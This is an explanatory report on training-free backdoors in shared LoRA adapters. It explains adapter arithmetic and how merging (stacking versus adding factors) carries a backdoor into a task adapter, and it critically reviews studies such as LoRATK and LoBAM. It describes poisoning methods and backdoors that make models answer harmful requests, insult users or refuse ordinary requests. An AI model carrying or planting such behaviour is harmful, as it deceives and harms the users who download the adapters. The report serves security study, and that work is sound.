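# Training-free backdoors in LoRA adapters and the trust placed in shared model weights

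## What a LoRA adapter is, what a backdoor is, and what training-free means

A LoRA adapter is a small file of numbers that changes how a large language model behaves. LoRA stands for low-rank adaptation, a method that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed in *LoRA* for fitting a big pretrained model to a particular job with little computing power. People make adapters for many tasks, including writing code, answering medical questions and playing fictional characters, and share them on public sites such as Hugging Face. Anyone with the matching model can download an adapter and attach it.

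A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker hides in a model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, a cue the attacker has chosen. The obvious way to put one in an adapter is to train the adapter on tampered examples, but researchers have also described methods that need no new training run on the adapter. They call these methods training-free, a term that covers several rather different procedures.

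### How an adapter changes a model

The computation in a language model is mostly multiplication of lists of numbers by large tables of numbers. A list x represents the text at some point inside the model. The model multiplies x by a table W and passes the product Wx to the next step. The entries of W are the model's weights, and pretraining on a large amount of text sets their values. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches the model a new task by continuing to train it and letting every weight change, which produces another complete copy of the model for each task.

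Hu and colleagues freeze W instead and learn an addition to it. The output becomes

Wx + ΔWx, where ΔW = BA.

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r is the rank of the adapter, and it is far smaller than d or k. Training moves only the entries of A and B. At the start B contains nothing but zeros, so the adapter begins with no effect and acquires one as training proceeds. (Some papers swap the two letters, so a formula with AB in it usually describes the same object.)

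A rank-1 example shows what each of the two matrices does. Let B be the column (1, 2, 0) and A the row (0.5, 0, −1). For the input (2, 5, 0), A yields 0.5·2 + 0·5 − 1·0 = 1, so the adapter adds (1, 2, 0) to the output. For the input (2, 5, 1), A yields 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, so the adapter adds nothing. A therefore determines which inputs the adapter responds to, and B determines what it adds to the output. An adapter of rank 16 has sixteen such row-and-column pairs for each matrix it changes. A backdoor similarly needs to make a large change for some inputs and almost none for the rest, although in a real model that selectivity builds up over many layers with non-linear steps between them.

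A LoRA adapter is much smaller than the weights it modifies. A 4096 by 4096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. A rank-16 adapter for it has 4096 × 16 = 65,536 numbers in each of A and B, for a total of 131,072, or 0.78% of the original. Doubling the rank doubles the adapter's size. In the largest case Hu and colleagues report, GPT-3 with 175 billion weights, a rank-4 adapter reduced the file stored for each job from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. They had guessed that the change a model needs for a new job is much simpler than the model itself. Their GPT-3 experiments supported this, since a rank of one or two was enough for matrices whose full rank is 12,288.

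The adapter file is small, but the product BA has the full 4096 by 4096 entries and can alter every weight in the matrix, though only in a coordinated pattern. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) shows experimentally that poisoned training data can reliably backdoor adapters. It notes that people seem to assume otherwise, because so few parameters under such a tight constraint would leave little room for an attack.

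Every adapter comes with a constant α. The software multiplies BA by α/r before adding it to W. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) targets four public adapters. One has rank 8 and α = 32, which gives a factor of 4, and another has rank 16 and α = 16, which gives a factor of 1. The same A and B would therefore change W four times as much with the first adapter's settings as with the second's. Since α/r is a single number, one can absorb it into B and write the whole change as ΔW = BA.

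The other setting is the list of target modules, the parts of the model that the adapter changes. Each layer of a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. Attention uses four matrices, called query, key, value and output. Hu and colleagues adapted only attention matrices and left the feed-forward part for later work. People have since begun adapting more of the model. *BaLoRA* (2026), a recent variant, describes standard LoRA as adding its matrices to every linear layer. In *LoRATK*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) surveyed shared adapters for four popular models and found two configurations to be the most common: query and value only, and all four attention matrices plus the feed-forward part.

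A user can keep the adapter as a separate file or fold it into the model by computing W + BA once and storing the result. Folding adds no computation at run time, because the folded model has as many weights as the original. Subtracting BA restores the original weights. But someone who receives only the folded model has no separate adapter to examine for a backdoor.

### What counts as a backdoor

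Backdoor research began with image classifiers, where the trigger might be a small pattern of pixels in a corner or a particular pair of glasses on a face. Triggers for language models can vary far more. In their survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) list single words, long text templates, whole topics and cues that carry over from one language to another. They suggest treating a trigger as a class of conditional patterns rather than a fixed string.

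Chen and colleagues give a definition made for adapters. Write M for the model with the clean adapter and M′ for the model with the tampered one. The tampered adapter counts as a successful backdoor if it meets three conditions:

1. The task still works: for every input x that belongs to the advertised job, M′(x) ≈ M(x).
2. The trigger activates the behaviour: on triggered inputs, M′(x) falls within a set of behaviours that the attacker has specified.
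3. Other inputs are nearly unaffected: for every x without the trigger, M′(x) differs from M(x) by less than some small ε.

The formal definition's activation condition requires only that the behaviour appear on some triggered input, so a backdoor that fired once in a thousand attempts would pass. The accompanying text requires the behaviour to appear reliably, which is plainly the intended meaning, but saying how reliably takes a measured rate. The separate condition on the task matters in practice, even though ordinary task inputs contain no trigger and the condition on other inputs already covers them. A prospective user will try the adapter on its advertised job and little else, so an attacker can satisfy that user while the adapter misbehaves widely on inputs outside the job.

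Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety training, so that it answers harmful requests it used to refuse, without any trigger. In their survey, Li and colleagues call this safety alignment drift and distinguish it from trigger backdoors, though they note that some attacks produce both. Testing with a few hundred ordinary prompts will often expose drift but won't reveal a well-made backdoor.

### Three numbers

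Three measurements correspond roughly to the three conditions. *Attack success rate* is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor behaviour appears. *False trigger rate* is the share of trigger-free inputs on which it appears. *Task performance* is the adapter's score on its advertised job, such as accuracy for a classifier or the proportion of personal details masked by a privacy filter.

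Suppose a tester runs 200 inputs with the trigger and sees the backdoor behaviour on 180 of them, then runs 200 inputs without the trigger and sees it on 6. The attack success rate is 90% and the false trigger rate is 3%. Neither rate means much without the other. When Chen and colleagues trained a backdoor into a public chatbot adapter by further fine-tuning, the attack success rate was 86% and the false trigger rate was 78%. The chatbot gave the attacker's slanted answers nearly as often without the trigger as with it, which any attentive user would have noticed. Its text-quality score fell only from 0.83 to 0.81, so a check of task performance would have missed the backdoor.

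The false trigger rate also needs a baseline. One adapter in the same experiments judges whether a text is safe, and the backdoor makes it pass malicious content as safe. The clean adapter made the same error on 4.7% of the trigger-free inputs, so a tampered version's rate should be compared with 4.7% rather than zero.

Not every paper reports all three measures. *LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on defence, gives only attack success rate and accuracy on a set of mathematics problems. Before any defence, five kinds of backdoor in adapters for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model averaged 77% attack success with 72% accuracy. These figures show that the backdoors work and that the adapters remain useful, but not how often the backdoor behaviour would appear without the trigger.

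### The two trained routes

The older way to plant a backdoor, which training-free methods avoid, is to poison the training data. The attacker collects ordinary examples of the adapter's intended task, mixes in examples that pair the trigger with the unwanted response, and trains one adapter on the mixture. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* uses this method to backdoor its adapters. The method requires training data for the task, and each new task requires another full training run.

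Alternatively, the attacker can download someone else's finished adapter and train it further on backdoor examples alone. This removes the need for the original data but still requires one training run per adapter. Liu and colleagues tried it in *LoRATK* on adapters for commonsense reasoning. With a Llama 3.1 model, the backdoor appeared on almost every triggered input, but the average task score fell from 87.5 to 41.3, which would deter the users the attacker hoped to reach. With a Mistral model and a different trigger design, the score fell by less than one point. An attacker could therefore hardly rely on further fine-tuning to preserve the adapter's performance.

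### Three meanings of training-free

In the literature on adapters, "training-free" mostly describes merging. In *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) train a backdoor-only adapter, which learns from backdoor examples alone, and then combine it with a benign adapter by arithmetic on the two sets of weights. They explicitly call this training-free because the benign adapter needs no fine-tuning afterwards. The backdoor-only adapter still has to be trained once, but it can then be merged into one task adapter after another without new training for each victim. *LoRATK*, a later and much larger study by an overlapping group, uses the term in the same way. This report calls the method *training-free merging*, meaning that it requires no training on the adapter being infected.

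A second meaning of "training-free" comes from work on model editing. Researchers had found that they could change a single fact in a language model, such as who runs a company, by using a formula to calculate a change to one or a few weight matrices. *BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) treats a backdoor as another piece of knowledge to write in, an association between the trigger and the attacker's output. Its method is a *closed-form edit* because it calculates the weight changes from a formula, which it applies to one batch of examples after another. But the formula requires the internal value that the edited layer should produce when the trigger is present, and the method finds that value by optimisation, searching for the one that makes the attacker's output most likely. The method is therefore training-free only in the sense that it involves no training run over the weights as usually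 understood.

*BadEdit* also changes the weights of the full model, not those of an adapter. Chen and colleagues argue that the approach cannot carry over to adapters because they do not expose the feed-forward layers that such edits usually change. This is too strong as a general claim. It holds for an adapter that changes only query and value matrices, but one of the four adapters in their own main experiments also changes the feed-forward layers, and the counts in *LoRATK* suggest that such adapters are common. A better reason for caution is that editing attacks may work less well on newer models. Li and colleagues tested several under uniform conditions for their survey and found that attacks that succeed on earlier models are much less effective on recent open ones.

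Strictly, training-free means without any gradient steps, the small repeated corrections by which neural networks learn. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2021) comes closest to demonstrating this. The researchers took trained image classifiers and set some of the weights directly, building a path from neurons that respond to the trigger to the output the attacker wants. Across four image datasets, the attack succeeded at least 96% of the time and reduced accuracy by at most about three percentage points. For deeper networks, however, they used an optimiser to adjust the trigger pattern so that the untouched early layers would respond to it more strongly. They also tested only image classifiers, which are very different from an adapter for a language model with billions of weights.

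"Training-free" also differs from "data-free", which means that the attacker doesn't need the model's original training data. Data-free backdoors are older than LoRA. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, describes a 2018 method in which the attacker generates artificial data from the model itself and then retrains a few of its layers. The attack by Chen and colleagues is also data-free. They have a language model write inputs suited to the target adapter's job, train a heavily poisoned adapter on the results, and merge it with the clean original. Although the attack ends with a merge, each new target requires its own training run, so the attack is not training-free as the merging papers use the term.

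### The attacker and what the attacker can obtain

In their survey, Li and colleagues classify attackers by what they can access. Some can slip examples into a victim's training data, some can read and change a model's weights directly, and others can only send data to a company's fine-tuning service and observe what it returns. An attacker who uses adapters needs no access to the victim's systems, because they publish a file that other people choose to download.

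The attacker needs few materials. In *LoRATK*, Liu and colleagues assume that the attacker has the public base model, a task adapter that somebody has already shared for it, and examples of the desired behaviour. Chen and colleagues note that a shared adapter comes with its weights, a configuration file naming the base model, the rank and α, and usually some documentation of how to phrase inputs. They assume that the attacker does not have the adapter's training data, and cite their own survey, which found that about 89% of adapters either have no released training data or were trained directly on public datasets. This figure supports the assumption less than it seems to, because an attacker can also download the public datasets. The assumption is still sensible, since an attack that works without the data also works with it.

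This attacker differs from the one in older backdoor research, where a victim might hand over the whole training job, as in the scenario Hong and colleagues consider, or download an entire model from an unknown source. Critics have long asked why anyone would download such a model when well-known companies publish tested ones for free. Liu and colleagues answer that adapters are different because they are quick to download and easy to try, no dominant publisher vouches for them, and a good score on some task is reason enough to pick one up. Good task performance attracts users, so the attacker cares a lot about it. The base model is usually genuine and comes from a reputable source, and the defence by Huo and colleagues relies on that assumption.

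After publishing an adapter, the attacker cannot make anyone download it, may never learn who did, and usually cannot type the trigger into someone else's copy of the model. In the *BadEdit* scenario the attacker does insert the trigger into prompts, which makes sense if the victim runs a public service that accepts text from anyone. When the adapter runs on a private computer, the attacker has no such access, so the trigger has to be something users will write themselves, such as a name or a topic. These users are also more exposed in one respect, because there is no operator to watch the outputs and step in when they go wrong.

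## How adding two adapters carries a backdoor across

Training-free merging starts with two finished adapters for the same base model: a task adapter with matrices B₁ and A₁, and a backdoor-only adapter with matrices B₂ and A₂. The attacker wants one file that does both jobs. Adapters act by addition, so a model with both attached computes

Wx + B₁A₁x + B₂A₂x,

and the ideal merged adapter has the update ΔW = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂. But an adapter file holds B and A separately, not their product. Some ways of combining the two pairs produce this sum, and the most obvious one doesn't.

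### Adding the factors and stacking them

The obvious way is to add the matching matrices, B to B and A to A. Multiplying out gives

(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁.

The last two products are cross terms, which nobody trained. In each product, A selects the inputs and B supplies the output, so B₂A₁ adds the backdoor's output to inputs that suit the task adapter, and B₁A₂ adds the task adapter's output when the trigger appears.

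Stacking avoids the cross terms. It puts B₂ to the right of B₁ and A₂ underneath A₁:

[B₁ B₂] · [A₁ ; A₂] = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂.

The result is exact because any product BA is a sum of column-times-row products, one for each unit of rank, and stacking adds the second adapter's terms to the first's. *FLoRA* (2024) uses the same identity in federated learning, where many parties train adapters on their own data and a server combines them. Stacking makes the file larger, since the merged adapter can have rank up to r₁ + r₂. For example, stacking a rank-16 adapter with a rank-8 adapter produces matrices sized for rank 24. Addition keeps the original rank but requires both adapters to have the same rank.

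A two-dimensional example shows the difference. Let the task adapter be B₁ = (1, 0)ᵀ, A₁ = (1, 0) and the backdoor-only adapter be B₂ = (0, 1)ᵀ, A₂ = (0, 1), where ᵀ turns a row into a column. The first coordinate of the input represents ordinary task content and the second represents the trigger. The first coordinate of the output represents the task behaviour and the second represents the backdoor behaviour. Stacking the adapters gives the identity matrix, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). Adding their factors gives (1, 1)ᵀ(1, 1), a matrix of all ones.

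| Input | Added by the stacked adapter | Added by the factor-sum adapter |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), ordinary | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (0, 1), trigger alone | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 1), ordinary with trigger | (1, 1) | (2, 2) |

With factor addition, the ordinary input (1, 0) produces the backdoor output at full strength. The merged adapter has rank 1, so it has only one row to apply to inputs, and that row responds the same way to ordinary content and the trigger.

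Weighted merges also distort the strength of each update. *Selective Aggregation for Low-Rank Adaptation in Federated Learning* (2024) finds that when the server averages the B and A factors of m adapters separately, every product is scaled by 1/m². With two adapters, each original update keeps a quarter of its strength, where a true average would leave it half. *Spectral Transformation for Layer-wise Global Rank Discovery in Federated LoRA* (2026) covers unequal shares, where an adapter with share p contributes its own update at strength p². If the task adapter has a share of 0.9 and the backdoor-only adapter 0.1, the backdoor's own product has a coefficient of 0.01, while each cross term has 0.09. Scaling each factor by the square root of its share instead restores the proper 0.9 and 0.1, but raises the coefficient of each cross term to 0.3.

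The cross terms also depend on how each adapter's product is split between its B and A matrices, which doesn't affect what the adapter does on its own. Multiplying B₂ by 10 and dividing A₂ by 10 leaves B₂A₂ unchanged, so the backdoor-only adapter behaves identically, but B₂A₁ becomes ten times larger. Flipping the signs of both B₂ and A₂ also leaves the adapter unchanged but reverses both cross terms. Predicting the leak in a factor-sum merge therefore requires looking at the matrices in the files, not just at how the two adapters behave separately.

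Work on ordinary merging also supports this. *LoRA Merging with SVD* reports that the cross terms lower performance and merging the products gives better results. In *LoRA Soups*, stacking (also called concatenation) with tuned weights for each adapter beat other model-merging methods by an average of 43% on mathematical word problems.

### Why a backdoor can survive the sum

When two adapters are summed exactly, the merged adapter adds B₁A₁x + B₂A₂x to the output, where the first term comes from the task adapter and the second from the backdoor adapter. For the backdoor to stay hidden, A₂x must be close to zero on ordinary inputs. The task adapter can also respond to triggered inputs, but its contribution must not cancel the backdoor's. A triggered input is usually an ordinary question that contains a trigger, like (1, 1) in the table, and both adapters contribute to the answer.

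Large models have enough dimensions for two adapters to use nearly perpendicular directions. In a space with 4096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/64, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. The directions in trained adapters aren't random, and even quite different texts have internal representations with a lot in common, so the real overlap may be considerably larger. Still, there is no general reason to expect two unrelated adapters to interfere with each other.

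Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this with benign adapters in *Decouple and Orthogonalize*. Without using any data, they slightly adjusted finished adapters to make their updates closer to perpendicular. The adapters performed about as well as before on their own tasks, and better than before when merged. In the same experiments, a plain weighted sum of eight adapters lost most of their benefit. Across eight language tasks, the small T5-base model averaged 75.7 without adapters, 84.6 with a separate adapter for each task, and 77.4 with the weighted sum. A backdoor that survives a merge of two adapters may well be lost when eight are merged.

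Overlap can make a merged backdoor fire on ordinary inputs or keep it from firing on the trigger. If the backdoor-only adapter in the toy example had A₂ = (0.6, 0.8), the ordinary input (1, 0) would produce 0.6 times the backdoor output even with perfect stacking, and the false trigger rate would probably rise. If the task adapter added (0, −1) whenever the trigger was present, the two outputs would cancel.

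The relative size of the two updates also matters. Zheng and colleagues found that LoRA adapters for different tasks differ in magnitude more than fully fine-tuned models do, and that the larger ones tend to dominate a merge. A backdoor update that is much smaller than the task update may have little effect, while a large one can degrade performance on the task. Halving an update halves what it adds at one layer but doesn't necessarily halve the attack success rate, which depends on whether the model's final choice of word changes. Copying one adapter's matrices into another's file without correcting for a different α/r factor can cause the same problems, because it changes the size of the update.

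The two adapters may also change different target modules. A backdoor spread across attention and feed-forward modules cannot fit unchanged into an adapter that covers only query and value matrices. Whoever merges them must either extend the task adapter to more modules or lose part of the backdoor.

None of this explains why factor addition should work. In the toy example, adding the factors leaks the backdoor output even though the two adapters are completely separate. Factor addition keeps the backdoor's own product, so the attack success rate could be high. But the cross terms could also raise the false trigger rate, which only a test on trigger-free inputs would reveal.

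### The 2024 experiments

The idea of merging a ready-made backdoor into another adapter comes from *LoRA-as-an-Attack!* by Liu and colleagues. They used Llama-2-7B with two task adapters, one for mathematics and one for writing code. One backdoor made the model's answers about a certain politician negative, and GPT-3.5 rated how positive each answer was from 0 to 100. The other inserted a brand name into answers about an unrelated company, and the researchers measured the share of answers that contained the name, which they call the injection rate.

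The researchers first trained the backdoors into the task adapters in the usual way. The maths adapter reached an injection rate of 92.5%, and in the other experiment the positivity score fell from 76.21 to 31.79. They then deleted one part of the infected adapter at a time to locate the backdoor.

| Part deleted from the infected maths adapter | Injection rate | Positivity score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 31.79 |
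| Query | 95% | 32.56 |
| Key | 90% | 29.74 |
| Value | 75% | 63.33 |
| Output | 82.5% | 58.71 |
| Feed-forward | 35% | 68.72 |

Deleting the feed-forward part cut the injection rate from 92.5% to 35%. For both backdoors, the adapter's score on MathQA, a set of math problems, stayed slightly above the clean adapter's 0.3022. Liu and colleagues concluded that the feed-forward part dominates backdoor learning, and that a backdoor and a task may be naturally separable. If so, an attacker could train the backdoor alone and add it later.

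The brand results fit this reading better than the politician results do. Deleting only the value part brought the positivity score back to 63.33, about 70% of the way to the clean level, so the feed-forward part was not the only part that mattered. Llama-2 also has three feed-forward matrices per layer, each larger than an attention matrix, so an adapter that covers all of them has more than half its weights there. Deleting those weights could be expected to do more damage than deleting the query part, wherever the backdoor is concentrated. The stable MathQA score is better evidence for separability, although the clean adapter had improved on the base model by only 0.0255.

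Liu and colleagues then merged a backdoor-only adapter for each behaviour into the clean maths adapter. The brand backdoor's injection rate rose from 0 to 90%, close to the 92.5% from direct training. The politician backdoor's positivity score dropped from 76.21 to 51.28, a little over half the drop from direct training. MathQA scores fell only slightly, from 0.3022 for the clean adapter to 0.2992 with the brand backdoor and 0.3012 with the politician backdoor.

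The test was probably small. Every injection rate in the paper is a multiple of 2.5 percentage points, as it would be with 40 test questions. If so, 90% means 36 answers out of 40, and merging and direct training differ by only one answer.

A more serious gap is that the results give the merged adapter's injection rate on questions about the chosen company, but not on unrelated questions. This matters because the published equation for the merge adds the factors (with the letters A and B swapped), so the merged adapter should contain both cross terms. The MathQA scores rule out severe damage to the model's mathematical ability, but they cannot show whether the brand name also appeared in answers about cooking or travel. The experiment therefore established that a backdoor can survive a training-free merge, but not whether it stays hidden afterwards.

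### When the user does the adding

In the experiment above, the attacker merges two adapters and publishes the result. A user who downloads two adapters and combines them performs the same sum. If one of them has a backdoor, the user unknowingly carries it into the combined model.

Combining adapters is useful because training data for a mixed skill, such as solving word problems by writing code, can be hard to get even when an adapter for each half of the skill already exists. Hugging Face's adapter library, PEFT, makes combining them easy, and the company's *🤗 PEFT welcomes new merging methods* describes several options. The "cat" option stacks the factors, accepts adapters of different ranks, and behaves as if both adapters were active. The "linear" option adds the factors and needs equal ranks. Other options prune small or conflicting values, or compute the full products and compress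 them back to a chosen rank. Hugging Face advises starting with "cat", which is sound advice for performance, but "cat" is also the option that preserves an infected adapter's update exactly. Hugging Face's *Model merging*, part of the documentation for PEFT version 0.19.0, still includes merging as a standard feature.

Liu and colleagues tested this situation by combining their maths and code adapters, with a backdoor in one of the two. When the infected adapter was the maths one, the injection rate was 80% and the positivity score was 45.38, compared with 0% and 78.33 for two clean adapters. When the code adapter was infected, the injection rate was 55% and the positivity score was 60. (The running text of the paper gives 90% and 51.28 for the first combination, but those are the figures from the earlier merge into the maths adapter. The table for this experiment has 80% and 45.38.)

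Combining the adapters lowered the maths backdoor's injection rate by 12.5 percentage points, from 92.5% to 80%, and the code backdoor's by 30 points, from 85% to 55%. The paper describes the two sets of results as similar and doesn't explain the gap. The gap could come from the relative size of the adapters, the cross terms, or how the second adapter affects answers about the company, but two adapters are too few to tell.

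The user would have seen nothing wrong with the skills they wanted, because both infected combinations scored above the base model on mathematics and code, though somewhat below the combination of two clean adapters. On code, the base model scored 0.174, the clean combination 0.228, and the infected combinations between 0.198 and 0.208.

An attacker who relies on users to do the merging has less control than one who merges first, because the attacker can't know which other adapters users will choose, what weights they will give them, or which merging option they will pick. But Liu and colleagues did nothing to prepare their infected adapters for merging, and the backdoors still survived. A defender can use the same arithmetic by adding a defensive adapter to the sum.

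*Colluding LoRA* (Ding, 2026) found that adapters can appear harmless alone but be harmful together, so checking each adapter separately may not be enough.

### Merging many models, and the problem of scale

Adding two adapters at full strength is a favourable case for a backdoor, whereas averaging six models reduces each model's update to a sixth of its strength. *LoBAM* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies the averaged case for image classifiers. In its main experiments, five benign contributors and one attacker each fine-tune the same pretrained vision model for a different set of images, and another person merges all six models. The attacker wants the merged model to assign any image with the trigger to a chosen class.

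BadMerging, an existing attack, succeeded on 98.56% of triggered images when the attacker fine-tuned the whole model, but on 57.33% with rank-8 LoRA. The drop was larger, from 98.27% to 35.30%, when the target images came from a different dataset than the attacker's own. Yin and colleagues suspect that LoRA changes the weights too little. The distance between the malicious model and the pretrained one, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes, was 129.37 after full fine-tuning but 5.30 after rank-8 LoRA. Such a small update contributes little to a merge when other contributors have changed the whole model.

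Their answer is to have the attacker train a malicious version and a benign version of the model with LoRA, take the difference between them, and amplify it:

θ_upload = θ_benign + λ(θ_malicious − θ_benign), with λ > 1.

θ denotes all the weights of a model. The subtraction removes most of what the two versions share, including the pretrained weights, so λ mainly enlarges the part related to the attack. This scaling raised attack success to 94–100% for three common merging methods. With AdaMerging, which learns how much weight to give each contributor, success was 71–90%, but it rose to at least 98% when the benign contributors also used LoRA. That fits the explanation based on scale, because the benign updates are then presumably small too.

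LoBAM builds on the finding by Liu and colleagues that backdoor and task are separable, and makes the stronger claim that some layers of the model serve the attack and others serve the task. The results don't depend on this stronger claim, because subtracting a benign model from a malicious one isolates the difference between them whether or not that difference is in separate layers.

Yin and colleagues also report that multiplying the malicious model by λ fails, with success below 1% once λ exceeds 2, and take this as evidence that the attacker must amplify selectively. But as written, that comparison multiplies the pretrained weights too, and tripling all of a network's weights would probably make it fail at nearly everything. Scaling only the malicious model's update would have been a fairer test.

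The merge in LoBAM needs no training, but the attacker has to train two models for it. LoBAM was tested on image classifiers, and its main results measure only attack success, so it provides little evidence about how a language model would behave on trigger-free text after such a merge. It adds to the 2024 experiments a reason to take scale seriously, because dilution in a merge can defeat a backdoor, and an attacker who expects the dilution can compensate for it.

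### Moving an adapter to another base model

So far the adapters have all shared a base model. An adapter can sometimes run on a different one, and its backdoor may transfer with it. This is easiest when the two models have the same architecture, because their matrices have the same shapes and the user can add BA to the new weights directly. Liu and colleagues did this with Llama-2-chat, a version of Llama-2 trained further for conversation and safety.

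The infected maths adapter's injection rate fell from 92.5% on the original model to 60% on the new one, where its positivity score was 53.84, compared with 75 for the clean adapter. The infected code adapter's injection rate fell from 85% to 15%, though it still lowered the positivity score from 72.51 to 58.71. The clean maths adapter raised the chat model's MathQA score from 0.2841 to 0.3065, whereas the clean code adapter lowered its coding score from 0.138 to 0.124. So the adapter whose skill transferred also kept more of its backdoor. This would make sense if both depend on how closely the new model's internal representations resemble the old one's, but two adapters are too few to establish a pattern. The paper describes the code backdoor as effective on the new model, which overstates an injection rate of 15%.

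For models whose matrices differ more, researchers have proposed ways of translating an adapter without training. Farhadzadeh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *LORA-X*, begin with the singular value decomposition, which writes a weight matrix as W = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are input directions, the columns of U are output directions, and the diagonal matrix Σ records how strongly W connects each pair. A LoRA-X adapter may only change those strengths for the strongest pairs, so it never introduces a direction that the base model lacks. To move the adapter, one projects its update onto the main directions of the target model:

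ΔW_target = U_t U_tᵀ ΔW_source V_t V_tᵀ.

The method keeps only the part of the update that lies along the target model's main directions. It also compares the two models' directions layer by layer and transfers the adapter only in layers where those directions are similar enough.

The restriction affects how well an adapter transfers. Farhadzadeh and colleagues tested this with image styles by moving adapters between two related image generators. The transferred LoRA-X adapter had an image-quality score of 0.307, compared with 0.296 for one trained on the target model. For an ordinary rank-32 LoRA adapter, the transferred version scored 0.247, compared with 0.315 for the trained one. Most shared adapters are ordinary ones, so they would be harder to transfer. Farhadzadeh and colleagues mainly tested models within one family, and their proposed measure of transfer difficulty is higher between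 families.

*Cross-LoRA* (Xia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to ordinary adapters and to language models from different families, including Llama, Qwen and Gemma. It takes the strongest directions of both models, fits a linear map from the source's directions to the target's by least squares, and uses the aligned directions to project the update. The published projection formula is hard to follow because its matrices have matching sizes only if the two base models have the same dimensions, while the method is largely meant for models with different dimensions.

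The reported benefit is small. Xia and colleagues give an average relative gain over the base model of 0.848% for transferred adapters and 0.976% for adapters trained directly on the target. Averaging the sixteen entries in their main results table gives a wider gap, with about 0.67% for transferred adapters and 1.32% for directly trained ones. In four of the sixteen cases, the transferred adapter scored exactly the same as the base model, which suggests it may have had little effect.

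Both papers evaluate benign adapters, so their results don't measure whether a backdoor would survive translation. Projection treats a backdoor update like any other, keeping the part along the target's main directions and dropping the rest. A backdoor could survive if it depends on directions that the source model uses heavily and the target shares. If it depends on a weak or unusual direction, it would probably vanish, even if the advertised skill survived. Liu and colleagues measured 60% and 15% after copying the adapter unchanged between two versions of the same model, so those figures don't settle the question either.

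## What experiments on merged backdoor adapters found

The 2024 merging experiments were too small to show how reliably a backdoor survives a merge, or whether the results extend to other tasks and models. In *LoRATK*, Liu and colleagues tested the same idea on a much larger scale, and their results are far less uniform than the paper's title ("LoRA Once, Backdoor Everywhere") suggests.

### The LoRATK experiments

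Most of the experiments use two base models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, and a smaller set uses Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The main comparison covers ten tasks: eight sets of commonsense reasoning questions, the medical exam questions in MedQA, and the short Python programming problems in MBPP. The eight commonsense sets share one body of training data, so there are three kinds of task adapter. Liu and colleagues trained five versions of each kind, each changing different target modules.

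The experiments used three backdoor objectives from BackdoorLLM, an existing benchmark. A jailbreak backdoor makes the model answer harmful requests, a negative-sentiment backdoor makes it insult the user, and a refusal backdoor makes it decline ordinary requests. The triggers are three fixed phrases. Each triggered input contains one of them in the first design and all three in the second. The figures below come from the one-phrase design unless stated otherwise.

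Liu and colleagues compared the two trained routes, mixed training from scratch and further fine-tuning of a finished adapter, with several kinds of merging. Plain merging adds a backdoor-only adapter that covers the same modules as the task adapter. Feed-forward-only merging adds a backdoor-only adapter that changes nothing but the feed-forward layers. (The paper's merging equation adds the factors, but a footnote specifies stacking, which avoids the cross terms.)

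For Llama on the commonsense tasks, the averages over all five module choices and all three objectives were as follows.

| Route | Task score (%) | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model without an adapter | 70.38 | – |
| Clean task adapter | 87.53 | – |
| Mixed training | 87.44 | 99.70 |
| Further fine-tuning | 41.28 | 99.83 |
| Plain merging | 85.86 | 55.33 |
| Feed-forward-only merging | 84.82 | 95.83 |

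Mixed training gives the best task score of the four attacks and an almost perfect attack success rate, but it needs a new training run for every task. Feed-forward-only merging comes fairly close and uses the same backdoor adapter for every task.

The 55.33 average for plain merging combines very different results. The jailbreak backdoor scored 100% with all five module choices, while the insult backdoor averaged 31% and the refusal backdoor 35%. With task adapters that change only query and key matrices, the insult and refusal backdoors each appeared on 1% of triggered inputs, and the jailbreak still scored 100%. Perhaps the jailbreak transfers more easily because the base model can already answer the request and only has to stop refusing. But commonsense training alone may also have weakened the model's refusals, in which case some of the 100% doesn't depend on the trigger. Liu and colleagues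 don't report how often the clean task adapters answered the same harmful requests, so their figures can't separate the two explanations. The insult and refusal results are more reliable evidence, and feed-forward-only merging raised them to about 94% and 95%.

Plain merging did even worse at first, when the adapters were trained on the benchmark's original answers. After a merge, the insult backdoor worked on 0.6% of triggered inputs and the refusal backdoor on 7.2%, averaged over both trigger designs. Liu and colleagues rewrote the answers before running the main comparison. They also note that the backdoor-only adapters worked almost perfectly before merging, so an attacker can't judge a merged adapter by how well its backdoor worked alone.

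How much further fine-tuning lowers the task score also depends on the backdoor's objective. For adapters on query and value matrices, the score stayed at 86.16 with the jailbreak backdoor but fell to 9.33 with the insult backdoor and 3.66 with the refusal backdoor. On several of the eight question sets, the score was zero. The model was probably insulting or refusing users on ordinary questions too.

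Liu and colleagues ran every experiment once. The insult and refusal rates are all multiples of half a percentage point, and the jailbreak rates fit multiples of 1/99, which suggests test sets of 200 and 99 inputs. Chance in the choice of test inputs could produce a gap of two or three points between two methods, but a gap of 40 points is well beyond that. Nobody knows how much the figures would change if the backdoor adapters were trained again from a different random start.

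### Why placement in the feed-forward layers matters

Liu and colleagues trained an insult backdoor into an adapter covering all four attention matrices and the feed-forward layers, then deleted parts of it in every combination. The attack success rate was 100% whenever the feed-forward part remained, even alone, and zero whenever it was deleted. This result is much more clear-cut than that of the 2024 deletion experiment, where 35% of the brand backdoor remained after the feed-forward part was deleted.

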